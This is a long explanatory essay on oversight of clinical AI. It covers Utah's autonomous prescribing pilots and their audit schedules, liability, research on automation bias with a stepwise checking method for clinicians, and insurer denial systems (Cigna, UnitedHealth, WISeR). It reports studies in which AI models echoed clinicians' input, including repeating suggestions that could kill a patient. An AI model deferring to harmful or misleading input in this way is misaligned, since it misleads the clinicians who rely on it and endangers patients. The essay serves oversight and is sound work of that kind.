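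The complaint is strongest for hidden defects. Suppose a vendor states that its program misses 5% of wrist fractures, but at one hospital it misses 10%. A doctor who sees 40 such fractures a year would see an average of four misses instead of two. Even if the vendor's figure were right, the doctor would see four or more misses in about one year in seven, so four misses would be weak evidence of a defect. A hospital group with 4,000 fractures a year would see about 400 misses instead of 200, which chance could not explain. Only the group can discover the problem, and it decides whether to keep the program.

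Holding physicians responsible for a program's error is much easier to justify when the error is visible in the patient's file. A physician does not need to know how a program works to notice that it has recommended penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. If physicians were not responsible for such errors, their review would add nothing.

The AMA's policies assign liability roughly where it belongs. Under these policies, physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. Whoever mandates a tool in a way that prevents physicians from reducing the risk should bear the liability. Developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The AMA exists to protect physicians' interests, which helps explain why its policies shift liability away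 from them, but the fracture example also supports the shift. The policies are advocacy positions and do not bind courts.

Time pressure is a harder case. A physician whose employer allows one minute per file may not have time to find the allergy in it. A board should count that pressure in the physician's favor when it chooses a penalty, but not as a full excuse, because the physician could have refused to sign files without time to read them. Since an employee can be fired for refusing, lawmakers have good reason to regulate the employer as well.

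### When no clinician decides

FSMB's 2024 rules are written for cases in which a physician receives the AI's output and then acts on it. Utah's pilots are designed to remove that step for most patients. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Nolla Health's acne program, in which physicians approve prescriptions in advance only for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the program prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

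The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the later stages differently, with weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. On either account, clinicians will not look at most prescriptions in the third stage.

People make some of the judgments in advance. The program can choose only among preapproved topical treatments, and it must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. To reach the second stage, it must reach 95% agreement with physicians and never have missed one of these exclusions. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, but if they saw the recommendation first, their agreement may partly reflect deference to it.

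The early reviews can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If 3% of prescriptions were seriously wrong, the first 100 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no serious error (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). If the rate were 0.5%, that chance would be about 60%. Later, if the program issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are seriously wrong, an audit of a random 10% would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). This risk may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, particularly as patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. It is more worrying for a blood thinner, which Doctronic's renewal program is allowed to handle.

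The later stages also make more financial sense. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month, which would not pay for much of a physician's time.

For every prescription outside the sample, the third stage appears to violate FSMB's rule that physicians must apply human judgment to any AI output. Utah's answer is to make a licensed physician the prescriber of record for each one. The state says physicians approve each refill "either directly or through the protocol" they set for the AI. A physician who approves a refill through the protocol would be judging the protocol instead of the patient.

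Utah has also promised not to discipline some of these physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers a provider who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. The state's licensing division agrees not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against that provider for those renewals. The state says in its FAQ that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with an agreement not to enforce them.

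Patients keep their right to sue, and companies in the program must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. A patient injured by the program may therefore get compensation even though no physician faces discipline. It would be unfair to discipline a physician over a prescription that the state allowed to go out without a physician seeing it, but a physician's name on that prescription suggests that a physician made a judgment when none did. Doctronic proposed to reduce this problem by labeling its renewals as AI-generated for pharmacists to see.

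A better rule would identify the company as the decision-maker and hold physicians responsible for the parts they control. It would require a physician who approves a protocol to show why its exclusions are adequate, one who audits a sample to examine every case in it, and one who sees a pattern of errors to stop the program. Each of these tasks requires independent judgment, which a physician can fail to exercise when auditing as easily as when prescribing.

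### Who sets the rules for autonomous AI

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The board does not consider a protocol enough. In its letter, which 11 of its 14 members signed, it wrote that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making". The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to do its own comprehensive assessment, and that the board's role was advisory.

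The first point answers the board's objection only for the first phase, because in the third phase physicians review only a random sample. The main disagreement is over the second point. If the AI's assessment is as good as a physician's, the patient has been reassessed, though not by a person. The board offered no evidence that the AI's assessment was worse, and the state had not yet collected enough evidence to show that it was as good.

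Other groups sided with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warned in July that human review was becoming "episodic rather than continuous".

The state's AI office now presents proposals to a working group of the medical board. Doctronic must now complete 250 physician-reviewed prescriptions within each group of drugs before review loosens, rather than 250 overall. Under the old rule, 240 blood pressure renewals and ten antidepressant renewals would have been enough to loosen review for both.

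Federal law may limit these pilots too. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration had signaled it did not plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She questioned whether Nolla's program is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law reserves prescribing for humans.

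In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker" (AMA, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). The policies also oppose letting AI replace physician review in insurers' coverage decisions. However, a resolution quoted in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) directs the association to study how regulators might license autonomous AI that performs clinical functions.

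The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, wants states to license AI medical services directly. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would separate informational from autonomous AI, sort conditions by risk, and forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of human practitioners. Washington's medical commission, by contrast, is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a license.

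Licensing the service would at least give a regulator power over whoever controls the software, which medical boards mostly lack. A regulator could suspend a faulty program everywhere in the state at once. But losing a license deters a physician partly because it ends a career, while a company may be able to replace one product with another. The suspicion of protectionism in the model bill is fair, since physicians have an income to protect, but the companies that sell the software also have a financial interest.

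FSMB announced its own AI workgroup on May 19, 2026 (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The workgroup will draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, focusing particularly on AI that performs clinical functions with limited or no direct physician supervision. FSMB asked it to cover physicians' oversight responsibilities, disclosure to patients, documentation, and the standard of care for the AI tools themselves.

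State legislatures may settle much of this first. According to Sherman, by June 2026 Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted programs to test health care AI under relaxed rules, and seven more states had bills pending. The workgroup is due to report in April 2027, when Nolla's pilot will have about six months left.

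## How clinicians can check a recommendation before accepting it

Medical boards expect physicians to have reasons for following an AI's recommendation, but they do not explain how to work them out during a busy shift. Suppose a hospital physician must decide where Mrs. Hale, aged 79, should go five days after surgery on a broken hip. A discharge-planning program recommends sending her home with visits from a physical therapist. Her wound is healing, her blood tests are normal, and she can walk 30 meters along the ward with a walker.

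The recommendation is plausible but wrong, because Mrs. Hale lives on the third floor of a building without an elevator and can't yet climb stairs. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Automation complacency*, in which sending a patient home looks safe on the data the algorithm has. The physician could catch the mistake by working in this order:

1. Form a provisional view before looking at the recommendation.
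2. Check that the program used correct facts about the patient.
3. Check that someone has tested the program on similar patients and for this question.
4. Compare the recommendation with the provisional view.
5. If they differ, look for a fact that the program lacks.
6. Decide.
7. Record the reason.

Researchers have run experiments on when clinicians should look at the recommendation, whether explanations help, and what extra information is useful. The other steps rest mostly on common sense, and none of the trials described below tested the whole sequence.

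### Forming a view first

Wrong advice can badly mislead clinicians who would otherwise have done well. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. The researchers chose the suggested ratings themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

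Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

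The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases may have been about twice as large. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Clinicians may be unaware that a program has influenced them. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which automation bias contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made when using AI, yet all the clinicians interviewed denied having been misled.

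Some evidence suggests that clinicians copy less in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as physicians working without it.

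The most direct test found no gain in accuracy when clinicians decided before seeing the AI's analysis, though the results above might suggest that they should always do so. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other first answered using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

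The physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did 8.9% better, which is less likely to be due to chance.

The trial shows that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer does not guarantee better decisions. The AI scored 87% by itself, so physicians who relied on it early were usually relying on a good answer. The trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, so it cannot show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong.

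The order of answering also affected the AI's output. Physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI was supposed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician may mistake such a list for an independent second opinion when it partly repeats their own diagnoses.

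*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of AI models on 61 published hospital cases. When the researchers added a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models became 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to list it. GPT-4o dropped by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The researchers also added bad suggestions for what to do next. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that expert raters thought could kill a patient, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

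A physician should write down their own view, wait for the program's answer before sharing it, and then compare the two. If they have already shared their view, telling the program how unsure they are helps. In three newer models that Lopez and colleagues tested, expressing uncertainty restored the accuracy lost to misleading input.

The best reason for clinicians to form a view before seeing a program's recommendation is that they can then see how it changes their answer. Everett and colleagues compared the answers some physicians gave before and after seeing the AI's input, and found that scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This comparison was impossible for physicians who saw the AI's analysis from the start.

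The view can be brief. For Mrs. Hale, the physician writes, "Rehabilitation unit for a week, still needs help getting out of bed."

### Checking the facts and the tool

A recommendation can be wrong because the program misread the patient's record, even if the reasoning is sound. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI reported that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual cutoff of 100.4 °F. One physician objected, and the AI withdrew the statement. Physicians should check the few facts that matter most to the recommendation and confirm that they are current and belong to this patient. In Mrs. Hale's case, the note about walking 30 meters is hers and dates from that morning.

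A program can also work from correct facts and still perform its task poorly. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, while random guessing would do so 50% of the time. A physician could not have discovered this from a handful of patients.

Hospitals should therefore give clinicians a short description of each tool, stating which patients its makers tested it on, what it predicts and how often it has been wrong locally. Suppose the physician reads that the makers of Mrs. Hale's program tested it on people recovering from planned hip replacements, and that it predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. People who have planned surgery are often fitter than people who have just broken a hip. And a patient can be stuck in a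 third-floor apartment for a month without returning to the hospital. The physician now has reason to give the recommendation less weight, but not to think it is wrong.

There is little direct evidence that either check improves decisions. Both are cheap, though, and the description of the tool needs reading only once.

### What an explanation can add

If the recommendation matches the physician's provisional view, the physician can usually accept it after considering whether both might rest on the same mistake in the record. If the two differ, an obvious next step is to read the program's explanation.

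*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the rest either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list did not clearly improve accuracy compared with working without AI.

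The list also made radiologists more likely to accept GPT-4's errors. When its top diagnosis was wrong, those who saw the list still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. This is surprising because a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt. Perhaps five options, each with a justification, look like the result of a thorough search.

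Spitzer and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the AI's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only an answer. GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant in cases where the versions of the advice were all right or all wrong.

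An explanation is more useful as a list of the factors the program used than as proof that its recommendation is right. For Mrs. Hale, the explanation lists her wound, blood tests, age and walking distance. These details are accurate and persuasive, but they leave out her home, so the physician knows to check that.

### Looking for the missing fact

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in an experiment that radiologists did not perform better on average when given an AI's predictions, but did when given contextual information about the patient. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both partly reflected the same evidence.

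Mrs. Hale's physician could easily make the same mistake. The physician's provisional view rested on Mrs. Hale needing help to get out of bed, but the program had already used the therapist's notes, which recorded that, so it is a weak reason for an override. The physician instead asks Mrs. Hale to describe how she gets from the street to her bed, and learns about the stairs. The therapist takes her to the hospital staircase, where she manages two steps.

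The physician now has a fact that the program lacked, and it bears directly on whether the patient can live at home. The patient should go to the rehabilitation unit. If her building had an elevator and she had help in the mornings, the physician should probably have dropped the provisional view and sent her home.

The note can be short: "Program recommends home with therapy. Lives on third floor, no elevator, managed two steps today. Rehabilitation until she can climb two flights." This meets the boards' demand for a reason. The next clinician can also see from it what would change the decision, and if several such notes appear, the hospital can add a question about stairs to the program. It is uncertain whether writing the reason down also improves the decision, since the trials did not test this.

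### Values that fill themselves in

Mrs. Hale's physician at least knew that a program had recommended something. A preset value in an order form is also a recommendation, but it takes effect unless the physician changes it.

*How Should Clinicians' Performance Be Assessed* (Richardson, 2020) comments on a fictional case in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Dr. R, a trainee in intensive care, puts a 60-year-old woman with severe lung disease on a ventilator, using the default pressure settings from the hospital's ordering system. Her breathing gets worse, probably because the ventilator has injured her lungs, and she dies within eight hours of admission. Dr. R tells the hospital's safety committee that he only now understands that the default settings were wrong for her. His colleagues and supervisors had used them for earlier patients.

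Dr. R never compared the settings with his own view because nothing prompted him to form one. Richardson believes an empty field would have made him think, though she adds that the defaults probably saved other physicians from simple input errors. As an example of how powerful defaults can be, she cites a US hospital where physicians referred up to 15% of eligible patients to cardiac rehabilitation when they had to request it, and up to 90% when they had to opt out.

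Richardson would spread responsibility among the trainee, Dr. R, the hospital, which probably gave no clear instructions, and the senior physician who should have checked the settings. She would judge Dr. R against other trainees using the same system, and would not discipline him if any of them might have made the same mistake. This standard is fair to a trainee but too forgiving for general use, because it would excuse everyone on a ward where nobody checks the defaults.

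She recommends that hospitals test defaults in low-risk settings first and explain how to use them. For the few settings where an error can kill a patient within hours, a hospital could also leave the field empty until the physician enters a value, then show the usual value for comparison. This would make the physician form a view first, but it would also remove some of the default's protection against typing errors, so the hospital should try it on a small scale too.

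### Giving more attention to riskier cases

Clinicians cannot examine every recommendation with equal care, and a large Swedish trial tested one way of dividing their attention. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women who had screening mammograms. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan without AI. For the other half, software estimated the risk of cancer, sent each scan to one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

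According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. This cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez reports that screening with AI still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it.

Extra detection would be less impressive if single readers were also missing dangerous cancers, so Gommers and colleagues counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but it gives no sign that reduced attention did harm. Screening caught 81% of cancers with AI and 74% without, and false alarms were equally common. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble.

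One radiologist's reading plus AI can count as independent judgment, because the radiologist still examines the scan and can call back a woman the software rated as low risk. But it is not the same as two independent readings, because a radiologist who sees the software's findings while reading is more likely to share its mistakes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, that avoided this by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

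In the Swedish design, the software's score, not a radiologist, determines whether a particular woman needs a second reader. People chose this policy and then tested it on a very large scale, which is a good way to adopt one. However, the trial does not show how much the single radiologist adds in the low-risk group, because every scan had at least one human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did in ScreenTrustCAD. The radiologist may therefore contribute little to detection in easy cases.

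Similarly, a hospital could have physicians go through all seven steps when discharging frail patients and, for other patients, check the main facts and consider what information the program could not have had.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

Clinicians who stop forming their own views may become worse at forming them. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

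The drop is worrying but may have other causes. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Only 19 doctors took part. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per colonoscopy did not change.

Two later studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI and showed no significant change from their starting level afterward. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*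 (2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 patients, found that detection without AI held steady over three years.

The Norwegian trial is stronger than the Polish study because it followed the same doctors through planned phases, but it was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven. Spotting polyps is also quite different from working out a diagnosis, so these studies provide little evidence about physicians who consult chatbots. For those physicians, forming a view before seeing the chatbot's answer is a low-effort precaution against skill loss, because it also gives them practice.

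### The costs of checking

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 631 seconds when they saw it first. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. Over forty such cases, the extra time would total roughly 40 minutes to an hour. These were difficult cases, though, and the increase was only about 9% to 15%. Forming a provisional view on a simple case might take a few seconds.

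A more serious problem is that physicians may worsen the answers of a tool that performs better than they do, as Goldberg's clinicians did. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their own experiment that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh the AI's predictions properly, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

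Both trials with written cases are somewhat unfair to physicians, because the physician and the AI receive the same text and neither can ask the patient for more information.

The results also support overriding a well-tested program only for a specific reason, such as a broken-leg fact, an error in its data, or a patient or question it was not tested for. Researchers still need to test whether physicians who follow the seven steps can keep to that rule. A hospital could start by randomly assigning some wards to use the steps and comparing their patients' outcomes with those on the other wards.

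## Bulk approval by insurers' doctors and public officials

Unlike a hospital physician checking one patient's discharge recommendation, some insurers' doctors and public officials sign so many recommendations that they could not spend even a minute on each. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 for people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Prior authorization means the insurer must agree to pay before the patient gets the treatment. At that scale, organizations have strong reasons to let software sort the requests and have a person sign the results.

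### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

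Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

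Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but one medical director's scorecard listed 121,000 denials in two months. If the scorecard is right, that doctor cannot have examined the patients' files. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, which allows about ten seconds per denial even if the doctor did nothing else. At a minute each, the denials would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

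Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, filed by lawyers for the two sides in a class action (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), Cigna adds that medical directors approved a denial only if they agreed with it after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one makes little difference to the duty of independent judgment, since a doctor can also rubber-stamp the result of a paper checklist.

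Cigna's better defense is that many of these claims may have had only one possible answer. If a plan does not cover a test for a given diagnosis, the doctor has nothing to judge. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. But then Cigna could have rejected the claims automatically and told patients that the codes did not match, much as Medicare does with wrongly coded claims. Instead, it sent van Terheyden a doctor's signed opinion that he had not needed the test, while an independent reviewer who read his medical record concluded that he had needed it.

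A second Cigna doctor had reviewed the case before that and upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Spending more time on a file does not help much if the reviewer requires evidence that only the denied test could provide.

The savings from PxDx depended on very cheap reviews. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a proper review could have cost. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

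In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for benefits because nothing they cited in their plans required Cigna to cover the tests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let some of them sue for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The remaining case is therefore mainly about how Cigna made its decisions, and the patients may be able to win even if the denials were correct.

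The case is still far from a verdict. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 removed one plaintiff and left two. Later that month, in a request to extend deadlines, Morbey and Nicholson (2026), lawyers for the two sides, reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed October 29 as the deadline for the patients' brief asking to represent a class. A similar suit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

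### UnitedHealth and the date of the next review

The suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns older patients who need a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The program uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much function they will regain and where they will go next. The families of several patients allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used these predictions in place of physicians to cut off coverage.

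UnitedHealth describes a more careful process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who review each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage. The coordinators use the program to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to check next whether the patient still qualifies.

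Even on this account, nH Predict can affect the outcome. Suppose it predicts a stay of 16 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16 instead of day 25. The physician may judge the case independently, but the patient faces a possible denial nine days sooner. The physician examines the case and the coordinator can choose another date, so this isn't rubber-stamping, but checking the physician's reasons would not reveal the program's influence.

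*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. In 2021 one of the company's committees approved a tool that cut the average review by six to ten minutes. In testing, another model led to faster reviews and more denials, which the committee attributed in its minutes to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed.

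That explanation could be true, since a good tool should find things that people overlook. But denials would also rise if reviewers felt pressure to agree with the tool, or if the company were trying to save money. The subcommittee's staff wrote only that insurers "may be pressuring" reviewers to follow the technology.

Appeals better indicate the quality of the reviews. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate for appealed naviHealth denials was 97%. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals may have included new documents, so most of the other denials may have been right. Still,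 insurers reversed about 17% of all denials (0.18 × 0.95).

UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before naviHealth's reversed denials. If so, the program cannot have caused those denials. Removing an algorithm does not ensure that the remaining staff will review cases well.

A judge dismissed most of the suit against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides state law, but kept the contract claims. As in the Cigna case, the remaining claims are about who made the decisions. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them. In an *Order* (2026) issued in March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and records of how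 it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors.

The personnel records may be the most revealing, because a company is unlikely to order its doctors in writing to obey a program. A bonus for short stays, or a reprimand for departing from the predicted date, could have much the same effect. UnitedHealth Group is still contesting the case, and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) is dated September 4. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

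### Laws that require a clinician to decide

State legislatures have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Texas's SB 815 forbids reviewers from using an automated system, even in part, to deny care.

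Arizona's HB 2175 comes closest to imposing a duty of independent judgment. It requires a medical director to personally review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This would cover a nurse's recommendation as well as a program's, which is sensible because a doctor can sign either without reading it.

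The California law is easier to enforce because it lists what the reviewer must consider. An investigator can check whether the doctor's screen displayed the patient's history. If the law required only that a doctor make the decision, an insurer could have a doctor sign whatever its software recommended. But state laws have limited reach, as the UnitedHealth families found when the court dismissed most of their claims.

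In a July letter to Humana, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that all three insurers it had investigated insisted that only human reviewers could issue final denials. The two senators who signed the letter asked what Humana had done since October 2025 to stop predictive technology from unduly influencing its clinicians, and how many of its reviewers were medical doctors. The second question matters because human review means little if an insurer has too few people to do it.

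### Medicare's own experiment

The federal government adopted a similar arrangement in January 2026. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) requires patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. Private companies review the requests, and Medicare invited them to use AI.

There is a reasonable case for such reviews. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) criticizes the program but acknowledges that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage unnecessary ones. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal officials said that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Doctors and patients, however, described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape.

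A human clinician must review every denial under WISeR, but the companies' pay gives them a reason to keep that review short. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, their pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but this safeguard depends on patients' willingness to appeal. If WISeR patients appealed and won as often as the nursing-facility patients did, a company would keep its payment for about 83 of every 100 denials.

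Early records suggest that the reviews went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for documents and obtained about 1,000 pages. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the pages show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published more records in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. According to Hanson, these include letters in which Medicare confronted four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials.

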